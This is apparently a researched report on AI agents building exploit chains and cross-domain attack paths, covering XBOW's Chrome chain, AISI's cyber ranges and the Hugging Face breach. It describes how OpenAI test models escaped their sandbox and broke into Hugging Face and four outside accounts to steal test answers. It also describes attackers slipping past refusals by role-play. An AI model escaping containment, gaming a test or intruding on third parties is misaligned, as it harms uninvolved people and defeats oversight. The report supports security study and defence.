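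According to Dolan-Gavitt, the XBOW researcher who built the chain with the agents, XBOW ran parallel searches with narrow goals, such as corrupting V8's memory or escaping the renderer, rather than asking one agent for a finished exploit. A separate effort worked on fitting the pieces together. The agents read source code, tested hypotheses, wrote proofs of concept and developed the stages of the exploit. The researchers chose the targets, supplied background, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which pieces to join.

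XBOW calculated from its usage logs that the six days cost roughly $40,000 in AI charges. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a Chrome chain would have taken four people six to nine months. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January and took two months to build its first full chain. The awarded chain came about seven months after the start, though XBOW had completed another chain in that time. The $40,000 also excludes salaries and everything XBOW spent before August. Still, once the team had learnt how, it could produce a new chain in less than a week.

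One version of the chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. XBOW had prepared for this by developing backup routes and giving every stage a fixed interface to the next, so it replaced only the stage that relied on that flaw.

In the notation used earlier, a spare step t can replace s if the attacker already has pre(t) and post(t) includes whatever the next step needs from s. The two flaws may have nothing else in common. If the attacker has a spare for a link, repairing that link does not break the chain, which weakens defenders' usual advantage.

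### Other teams, with more and less human help

A researcher at Hacktron AI worked on Chrome with two models, about three months apart. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* describes the first attempt, in which Claude Opus 4.6 spent a day building a working exploit for a V8 flaw from the record of its patch. The exploit could not escape V8's sandbox. The researcher saw that a second flaw was needed, picked one from Chrome's public list that escaped the sandbox, and told Claude to join it to the first. Claude wrote the code, and the chain was complete after four days.

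For the second attempt, described in Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, he set a task similar to ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a more powerful setting of the model XBOW used, took over the renderer of a recent Chrome version with what he calls limited nudges. It divided the work among other agents and checked its assumptions before building on them. A renderer exploit alone does not get past the outer sandbox.

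The security firm Calif completed a longer chain by the first week of June. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes five flaws that led from V8 to the part of Chrome that handles graphics. The team worked part-time for three months, used Gemini, Claude and Codex for most of the work, and collected $117,000 in rewards from Google. Calif credits AI with a large share of the work, but the AI was helping skilled people work faster.

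In July, Searchlight Cyber gave an AI much more of the job. The firm asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find an exploit chain in WordPress, the software behind many websites, that would let a visitor who had not logged in run code on the server. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the instructions, adapted from a prompt OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem, allowed up to four agents and required at least six hours of work. After just over ten hours, the model had a complete chain that led from the public website to the database behind it, and from there to control of the server. Two other firms, Calif and Hacktron, independently reproduced the chain, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026).

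Searchlight Cyber puts the cost at $25, compared with XBOW's $40,000. WordPress has nothing like Chrome's nested sandboxes, and the cost of a successful run doesn't include the runs that failed. Anthropic's run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed.

AI can also build exploit chains by starting from published patches instead of looking for unknown flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight full Windows chains this way.

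### Five platforms in October 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes what it calls five attack chains, which an unreleased research model built against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Only some of them clearly combine several flaws.

| Platform | Effect of the attack | Evidence of several flaws |
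|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code on a Mac when someone opens a page | Four flaws |
| Safari | Lets a malicious site read data from other sites where the user has logged in | Anthropic calls it an exploit chain |
| Android | Copies data from a locked phone over USB | Not established |
| Windows | Crashes a server over the network | One CVE entry listed |
| Linux | Gives a stranger root over the network | One CVE entry listed |

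The Chrome chain is the best documented. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) describes its four flaws. The first corrupted V8's memory, and the second let the attacker escape V8's sandbox and take control of the renderer. The third let the attacker read memory belonging to the more privileged browser process and learn how it was laid out. The fourth, in Chrome's sign-in feature, let the attacker run code outside the sandbox.

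The Hacker News lists one CVE entry each for Windows and Linux. Under the CVE Program's counting rule, that suggests a single flaw, or several that can't be fixed separately. Attackers use chains to get past barriers, so they don't need one when a flaw is already behind those barriers. The Linux attack may still be the most dangerous of the five for servers that use multipath TCP, which sends one connection over several routes, because it needs no login or user action.

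Anthropic says that the work took only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". It does not break this down by task, so outsiders can't tell whether a person suggested a promising component, rejected a dead end or proposed joining two of the flaws. The fixes are easier to check, because Google's release notes credit an Anthropic employee, "assisted by Claude", for some of them, and Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude. Anthropic reported 62 Chrome flaws that Google rated critical or high and had fixed by version 156. Thirteen of them were sandbox escapes, any of which could in principle have been the last link of a chain.

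### Who did which task

The table divides the work in each case. "Not stated" means that the published account does not settle who did it.

| Case | Choosing the target | Finding flaws | Writing exploits | Deciding which to join | Repairing the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, browser chain | People | Model | Model | Model, by Anthropic's account | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, Linux chains | People | Model | Model | Model | Not stated |
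| Firefox test, ExploitBench, ExploitGym | Testers | Supplied to the model | Model | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Opus 4.6 on Chrome (Hacktron) | Person | Both flaws already public | Model | Person | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on Chrome (Hacktron) | Person | Probably supplied | Model, with limited nudges | Not stated | Not stated |
| Calif's Chrome chain | People | People and AI, shares not stated | Mostly AI | Not stated | Not stated |
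| WordPress chain | People | Model | Model | Model | Not stated |
| XBOW's Chrome chain | People | Agents, with people redirecting them | Agents, with people challenging results | People | A prepared spare; who chose it is not stated |
| Unreleased model, five platforms | People gave the first prompt | Model | Model | Model, by Anthropic's account | Not stated |

In every case, people chose the target or at least wrote the first request. AI did most of the exploit writing. The cases differ most in who decided how to combine the vulnerabilities into a chain. In the XBOW case, which has the most detailed account and the largest reward, people made that decision. In the WordPress case, people asked for a chain and left the model to find one.

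### How far to trust the results

Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview, produced the early evidence about it. In April, Carlini and colleagues had to withhold most details because software makers had patched fewer than one percent of the flaws. They instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their documents, so that they could later prove the documents already existed. They also had contractors review 198 of the model's vulnerability reports, who agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. This review supports the claim that the individual flaws were real and serious, but it provides little evidence about the chains.

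Building a chain requires both finding flaws and exploiting them, and Anthropic's most striking numbers, such as the 181 Firefox exploits, cover only exploitation. *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC Blog, 2026) argues that the ability to find flaws comes largely from the harness, the software that divides up the work, feeds it to a model and checks the results. It describes such workflows built around ordinary commercial models and reports that they replicated the restricted model's success in finding flaws. If this is right, restricting one model does little to keep this ability from attackers.

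The argument is much weaker for exploitation. ExploitBench ran all models in the same harness, and Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases while the others gained it in none. One other model did so in 2 cases when its developers used their own harness, so the harness helped but left most of the gap. Hacktron's two attempts suggest the same, although the tasks weren't identical. The person had to supply the missing link for Opus 4.6, while the later model needed only nudges.

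Evidence that AI can build working exploit chains also comes from firms other than Anthropic. XBOW and Searchlight Cyber both built them with a public model from another company, within about four months of Mythos Preview's announcement. Google paid for XBOW's chain, which suggests that it worked, and two firms reproduced the WordPress chain.

The later results also support part of the APNIC argument, because XBOW's success depended heavily on how its researchers had organised the agents. None of the teams has published a test in which part of a model's finished chain stops working and the model has to detect the failure, replace that part and continue without help.

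## Attack paths that cross from one system to another

An attacker who takes control of a browser or a web server usually wants to reach other machines, such as those that hold customer records, run the payroll or control a production line. Other people usually manage those machines, under different rules. A domain is a group of systems under one set of access rules, such as an office network, a cloud account, a factory network or a supplier's network. (Windows administrators use the word more narrowly, for computers that share one Active Directory.) A cross-domain attack path passes through at least two domains.

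The set H of things an attacker has can include positions and rights in several domains. A step crosses from domain A to domain B if it depends on a position or right in A and gives the attacker a new one in B. Learning the name of a machine in B isn't a crossing, although it may make one possible. At the invented company with four findings, the last step was a crossing because the attacker took a key from the company's own network and used it in a cloud account.

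Different teams, and often different companies, maintain the barriers along a cross-domain path. XBOW's Chrome chain got past several barriers, but they were all inside one product, which Google maintains and could fix with updates. Many of the steps in a cross-domain path are valid logins, which no software update will stop.

Attacks that cross systems are also harder to rehearse. Chrome's code is public, so an agent can practise on its own copy any number of times. An outsider rarely knows how a company's office network connects to its factory and has to find out on the live network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

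A chain inside one product can still be part of a cross-domain path. For example, the chain attackers used against Ivanti's VPN appliance in October 2026 gave them control of a machine at the edge of the office network.

### What joins domains

Suppose a dairy has an office network, a cloud account for its ordering website, and a bottling plant. An outside firm maintains the plant's refrigeration. Each of the four has its own accounts and administrators, but the dairy couldn't operate if they were completely separate.

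Some of the connections are shared credentials. A program in the office fetches orders from the cloud every night, so a key to the cloud account is stored on an office computer. An intruder who finds the key has the same access as the program. A person who uses the same password in two domains creates a similar, unplanned connection.

The refrigeration firm is a trusted supplier. It has a permanent login to the plant so that its engineers can respond to faults at night, and an intruder who breaks into the firm gets that login. Software makers are also trusted suppliers, because customers install their updates without inspecting them. The dairy can't repair flaws in a supplier's network and probably never hears of them, so it can only limit what the supplier's login or software may do.

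An automated pipeline is a series of programs that passes code or data from one system to the next without a person handling it. When the dairy's programmers save a change to the website, a pipeline tests it, assembles the new version and installs it in the cloud. Someone who can alter the pipeline's input may be able to run a program on the last system without having a login there. Pipelines that handle only data should be safer, because data isn't supposed to run as a program.

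Remote administration is the most powerful of these connections. A technician in the office who manages the plant's computers needs broad rights to install software and change settings. Whoever controls the technician's computer has those rights too. Careful organisations therefore give administrators a separate computer that they use only for administration.

Such connections are easy to overlook because they link systems run by different teams. The office team may assume the cloud team is responsible for the stored key, while the cloud team doesn't know the office has a copy. Both teams could fix every flaw on their own lists, and an attacker could still use the path.

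People built cross-domain attacks long before AI agents could. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, spread from Windows computers to the industrial controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The control network had no direct internet connection, so the program travelled on USB drives. It used four Windows zero-days and stolen certificates that made its components appear to come from legitimate companies. When it reached a computer with the right engineering software, it used that software's normal functions to reprogram the controllers. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Its makers had to know a great deal about the plant beforehand because Stuxnet could only follow the plans they had written into it, whereas an AI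 agent can examine an unfamiliar network and work out a route as it goes.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Researchers measure how well agents do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or measuring attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built two for its early work. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower", a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

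The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections of the network, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack runs from a first survey of the network to complete control of it. AISI explains that in both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, experts arranged the machines, services and flaws into a sequence, and the model starts with access to the network. The ranges therefore don't test whether a model can get in from outside. Moving between subnets isn't always a domain crossing, since the same accounts may work in all of them. Cooling Tower is closer to the Stuxnet attack because it has industrial sections as well as ordinary IT ones.

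AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Judging by a later AISI chart, they were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

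The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but by AISI's estimate those steps were less than half of the work. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for them and about 14 for the whole range, and later raised the total to 20. On Cooling Tower, the newest of the seven models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

#### The effect of more computing

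Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 percent. AISI found that progress grew log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps, and it saw no levelling off within that range. The person running the model can get this improvement by paying to run it for longer, without any extra skill.

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If every further tenfold increase also added about six steps, the model would need tens of billions of tokens to average all 32. A larger budget helps an attacker whose model is already close to finishing, but it is an expensive way to make up for a weaker model.

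#### The first complete attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. It did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT sections, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

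AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rate on The Last Ones doubled without a new model release. On a path this long, a small improvement at each step is enough to double the completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model with a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step would finish 30 percent of its attempts, and raising that rate to about 98.4 percent would let it finish 60 percent.

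OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI first reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), and later reported 3 of 10. On AISI's expert-level tests of single skills, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which model is better at long attacks.

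By then the tests of single skills were becoming too easy. AISI uses them to estimate the longest task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend and succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, so AISI could no longer measure the models' upper limit well.

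Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in the same comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, significantly below the leaders on this range. Even so, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI policy, concludes that a small set of closed models are no longer the only ones that can carry out complete attacks on weakly defended company networks.

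#### What the ranges lack

Neither range had active defenders or the security software that companies commonly run. Setting off an alert also carried no penalty, so a model could try every login and scan every machine without avoiding detection. The scores therefore measure whether a model can find and follow an attack path when nobody interferes.

This could make a large difference in a real network. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which introduced a set of ranges with some defences on the machines, similarly found that agents left warning signs a defender could have used. The agents got past some of these defences, but they missed less visible parts of the networks,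 varied greatly from run to run and had trouble with long sequences of steps after breaking in.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a route to the target. The models had to find whatever its designers had missed when they tried to build a secure network.

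The range has three separate Active Directory installations, for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, so its attack paths cross domains. Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most powerful accounts, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines blocks known kinds of attack. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login. It tries to obtain the main administrator's hashed password in the research domain, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

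On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done this in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts, which are in the table with the earlier results.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
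| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens. AISI had allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the improvement since April. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

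The models received only the objective. To get past the hardened services, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learnt on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Repairing a tool during an attack is close to repairing a broken exploit chain without help, a skill that remains untested.

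*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the reservations in AISI's technical report. The most important one for judging the result is that a mistake in the configuration of the range's router let the models reach protected internal services directly, without first taking over the externally facing machines as the designers had intended. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and finding one is part of an attacker's job, but the result doesn't show how the models would have done against the intended design.

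The defences were also incomplete. The security software worked automatically, with no person or AI responding to its alerts. AISI had switched off one Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the patches released from September onwards. The network was small, had no real users and, unusually for today, didn't use any cloud services. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the public wouldn't get the same help from these models.

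Other limits may have lowered the results. AISI expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve them. The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling all organisations that progress in AI changes how they should calculate risk.

### The Hugging Face breach

Five months before the Zero Energy results, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion.

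The agents entered through Hugging Face's automated pipeline for processing datasets. Two weaknesses in the pipeline let the contents of an outsider's dataset run as code on the company's processing machines, called workers. The agents supplied a malicious dataset and were soon running their own code on a worker.

From the worker, the agents gained control of the node, the machine on which such jobs run. There they collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and for its clusters, groups of machines that the company manages as a unit. They used those credentials to spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack path relied on two flaws in data processing, on too little separation between a job and its machine, and on credentials that gave access to other systems.

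The agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software packages. When it disclosed the breach, it was still checking whether they had reached customer or partner data.

#### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in the signals that its security systems produce. The monitoring detected the agents' breach by correlating several signals, none of which revealed it alone.

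Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend. They worked from many short-lived environments and moved the servers that directed them from one public service to another. Some of their actions were decoys. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, and a person reading it would have needed days to work out which ones mattered.

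Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents, which within hours reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from the decoys. AI monitoring had detected the intrusion but had not prevented it from spreading to several clusters. The company later improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

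#### Why hosted models refused to help

The analysis almost failed because of safety filters. Hugging Face first tried leading models that run on their providers' computers. To investigate the log, it had to send them many real attack commands and fragments of malicious programs. The filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one, so they blocked the requests.

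Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the log, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, but said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The filters make misuse harder for an attacker who depends on a hosted model, but in this case they hindered only the defender, since no such filter restrained the intruders.

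#### OpenAI's attribution to its own models

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running on OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, during an internal test. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off its usual filters to measure the most they could do. Hugging Face had not known whose model was involved, and had wrongly guessed that the attacker had either tricked a hosted model into helping or used an unrestricted open-weight one.

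The test was ExploitGym, on which Anthropic had also measured its models. The models being tested first left OpenAI's isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the solutions to the test, and broke in to find them. By OpenAI's account, they found secret information that they could use to cheat. OpenAI believes they were fixated on this narrow goal, and says they got through real systems without access to the source code.

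OpenAI's description of the route differs slightly from Hugging Face's. OpenAI says a model used stolen credentials, among other means, to run code on Hugging Face's servers, whereas Hugging Face says that running code there led to the theft of credentials. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI was describing one example and the agents may have used more than one route.

A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and prepare material for the attack, and another to store data. They only read the contents of the other two, which played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. The complete path ran through OpenAI's research network, the accounts of uninvolved people and Hugging Face's clusters, so no single organisation could have seen all of it.

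This was the most serious of several cases. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced before resuming most of its testing.

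### What the ranges predicted

Results on the ranges had suggested that models could carry out a long attack without human direction, and the breach confirmed it. The agents broke in, gained privileges, collected credentials and moved on to other systems, much as they would have to in The Last Ones. OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured in simulations apply in the real world. AISI also saw this in a more controlled setting, when its staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. AISI reports finding and fixing several real issues in two weeks.

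However, the results were a poor guide to which targets were safe. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The more capable prototype may have done the difficult parts, and OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which model did what. But the targets also differ. Zero Energy has few services and no users, and its designers had spent months securing it, while Hugging Face constantly has to accept files from strangers. A model that can't get through a small, hardened network may still break into a large one with many more places to attack.

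The ranges also gave models a connection to the target network at the start, while the agents in July had to find their own way in from the internet. More importantly, AISI told its models what to attack, but OpenAI's models chose to attack Hugging Face themselves, as a means of doing well in a test on something else. A range with a fixed objective can measure how well a model attacks, but not whether it will attack a target it wasn't given.

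The breach gives some support to both sides on the question of noise. The NCSC thought in March that attacks by AI were fairly easy to detect, and Hugging Face did detect this one. But the agents had already spread through several clusters and read internal data. A conspicuous attack can still succeed if it finishes before anyone responds, and the fastest run on Zero Energy took little more than five hours. The July agents also may not have been trying to hide. Their goal was a set of test answers, and an attacker with more to lose might have instructed them to work slowly and quietly.

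One breach can't show how often such attacks work, and undetected attacks go unreported. Criminals and states are using agents too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness.

### Where the path could have been broken

A fix or narrower permissions at any of several points along the path through Hugging Face would have stopped the agents or limited what they reached. The measures in the third column are inferences from the path, and those in the last column come from Hugging Face's account.

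| Step | What the agents gained | What could have stopped it | What Hugging Face did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset's contents run on a worker | A position inside the company | Processing that can read a dataset but never run it | Closed both weaknesses |
| From the worker to the node | Control of the machine beneath the job | Stronger separation, so that a job has no rights over its node | Rebuilt the affected nodes and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters |
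| Collecting credentials on the node | Access to cloud services and clusters | No powerful credentials on machines that handle strangers' files | Revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution |
| From one cluster to others | Internal datasets | Credentials that work in only one cluster | Added further safeguards to its clusters |

Repairing the two weaknesses in data processing would have prevented this attack. Hugging Face runs the pipeline itself, so it could repair them without waiting for customers to install anything. But it would have had to know about the weaknesses first, and OpenAI described the agents as using zero-days. The repair also protects only against attackers who need those two weaknesses. Agents with a large budget can look for another way onto a worker, just as XBOW prepared backups for parts of its Chrome chain.

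Hugging Face could have narrowed the worker's permissions without finding the flaw. It could have assumed that an attacker would someday take over a worker, and checked what the attacker would find there. Processing a dataset requires permission to read the dataset and to store the result. If the machine had held only a one-hour credential limited to those two tasks, the agents would have found little to steal after breaking in. They might still have looked for flaws in neighbouring systems, but they would have had to start again at each one. Limiting the credentials is therefore the most promising way to break the attack path, although the first repair would have prevented more if anyone had known to make it.

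Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Each job needs its own credential, and when a programmer changes what a job does, someone has to update its permissions or the job will fail. People give out broad, permanent credentials largely to avoid this work. A large company also has many thousands of permissions, and choosing which ones to narrow first requires a method for comparing whole attack paths.

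Revoking the exposed credentials that the agents found elsewhere would have hindered them less. If they had lost the account that relayed their traffic, they could probably have relayed it another way, since they were already using several free public services that required no break-in. The owners should still revoke such credentials to protect themselves.

OpenAI could also have broken the attack path before it reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on the company's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI plans stronger access rules across its research network, tighter confinement of running programs, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. These measures overlap with those at Hugging Face because, at both companies, a system meant to do one narrow job had a way to reach much more.

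Zero Energy shows the risk of relying on narrow rights alone. Its designers had separated the three parts of the company and given administrators their own computer, but two models still reached the research domain every time, helped by the mistake in the router. A defender who had drawn the network from its design documents would have shown a barrier at the router and left out the path that the models could use.

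## Does autonomy make chaining more dangerous?

The argument that it does has five premises:

1. A shortage of skilled labour has limited how much chaining attackers do.
2. AI agents loosen that limit.
3. Attackers can obtain such agents.
4. Defenders leave many minor flaws unrepaired.
5. Defenders gain less from AI than attackers do, or gain it later.

The argument needs all five premises. If defenders had already repaired their minor flaws, agents would find little to combine. If defenders gained as much from AI at the same time, they could remove chains as quickly as attackers built them. Most of the disagreement is about this last premise.

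### Scarce skill and labour

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains the economics behind the first premise. Working out how a piece of software behaves, then building and testing an exploit for it, costs about the same whether ten people use the software or ten million. Attackers therefore concentrated on widely used products and valuable victims, and used simple automated tools against everyone else. Defenders came to rely on this, assuming that nobody could afford to break through several layers of protection at an ordinary company.

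One could object that an attacker has to do this work only once, because a chain through a popular product can be copied. A few experts can then supply many criminals. After a working demonstration of the Juniper chain became public in 2023, people without the skill to build it could run it.

This is true of chains inside one product, but much less true of attack paths through a particular company. At the retailer described earlier, the intruder needed a password that one technician had saved in a file. No ready-made program comes with details like that, so someone has to explore each victim's network afresh. The shortage of labour has probably protected companies more from cross-domain paths than from exploit chains in common software.

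### What agents change

Agents have made both kinds of work cheaper, as XBOW's Chrome chain and the runs on Zero Energy showed. Attackers also use AI for tedious work that few people would do by hand. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) that a group called APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

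However, agents make mistakes, and one mistake in a chain can waste all the work before it. If a chain has k steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^k. A four-step chain succeeds 6.25 percent of the time when each step has a 50 percent chance of success, and about 66 percent of the time when each has a 90 percent chance. In this example, an agent that is 1.8 times as reliable at each step is about 10.5 times as likely to finish the chain.

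#### Retries and detection

An agent can usually retry a failed step. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of success within r tries is 1 − (1 − p)^r. With three tries per step, a step with a 50 percent chance per try succeeds 87.5 percent of the time, and a chain of four such steps succeeds about 59 percent of the time, up from about 6 percent without retries.

Every try also gives the defender a chance to notice. Suppose that on each try the defender has a probability d of detecting the attacker and throwing them out before the try has any effect. A try then succeeds unnoticed with probability a = (1 − d)p and fails unnoticed with probability b = (1 − d)(1 − p). The chance of completing a step within three tries is a + ab + ab². The table applies this formula to four steps.

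| Conditions | Each try works 50% of the time | Each try works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step, no detection | 6.25% | 66% |
| Up to three tries per step, no detection | 59% | 99.6% |
| Up to three tries, 10% risk of detection on each | 31% | 63% |
| Up to three tries, 30% risk of detection on each | 7% | 21% |

Without detection, retries almost make up for a mediocre agent's lack of skill. With a 30 percent chance of detection on each try, the mediocre agent's success rate falls back to nearly what it was without retries, and even the good agent fails about four times in five. The good agent stays ahead partly because it needs fewer tries and so sets off fewer alarms.

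In this model, the defender responds immediately. When the response is slower, as it was at Hugging Face, speed can matter as much as stealth to an attacker.

#### When the steps are not independent

Retries help only if the next try could turn out differently. If "50 percent" means that half of all networks have the necessary weakness, repeating the step in a network without it will never work, and the chain's success rate stays at 6.25 percent however often the agent tries. To do better, the agent has to reach the same result another way, as Mythos Preview sometimes did in ExploitGym.

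Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose each step works 90 percent of the time at the half of companies that maintain their systems badly, and 10 percent of the time at the half that maintain them well. The average for a single step is 50 percent. But a four-step chain works about 66 percent of the time at the first group and almost never at the second. That is about 33 percent overall, roughly five times the 6 percent you get by multiplying the averages. Dependence can also work against the attacker, for example when an early exploit crashes the machine that every later step needs.

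An attacker who only wants money doesn't need a high success rate against any particular company. At a 6.25 percent success rate, an agent that attacks 1,000 companies breaks into about 62 of them. Zhuo and colleagues base much of their case on this arithmetic, assuming an attacker who wants the most profit from many victims and for whom failed attempts cost almost nothing. Under that assumption, an agent can be dangerous without being an expert hacker. The assumption fits criminals better than spies, who often need to get into one specific place unnoticed.

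### Whether attackers can get capable agents

According to Google's May report, attackers buy anonymous access to premium models through middlemen and use automated sign-ups to move between trial accounts. Some get around a model's refusals by telling it that it is a security expert doing research. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that Google suspects of running an open-weight model inside cloud accounts it had broken into, where no provider could monitor the model.

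Security testers publish free frameworks that turn a model into an attacking agent. They intend them for legitimate use, but criminals download them too. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists five that attackers now run. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies, among others.

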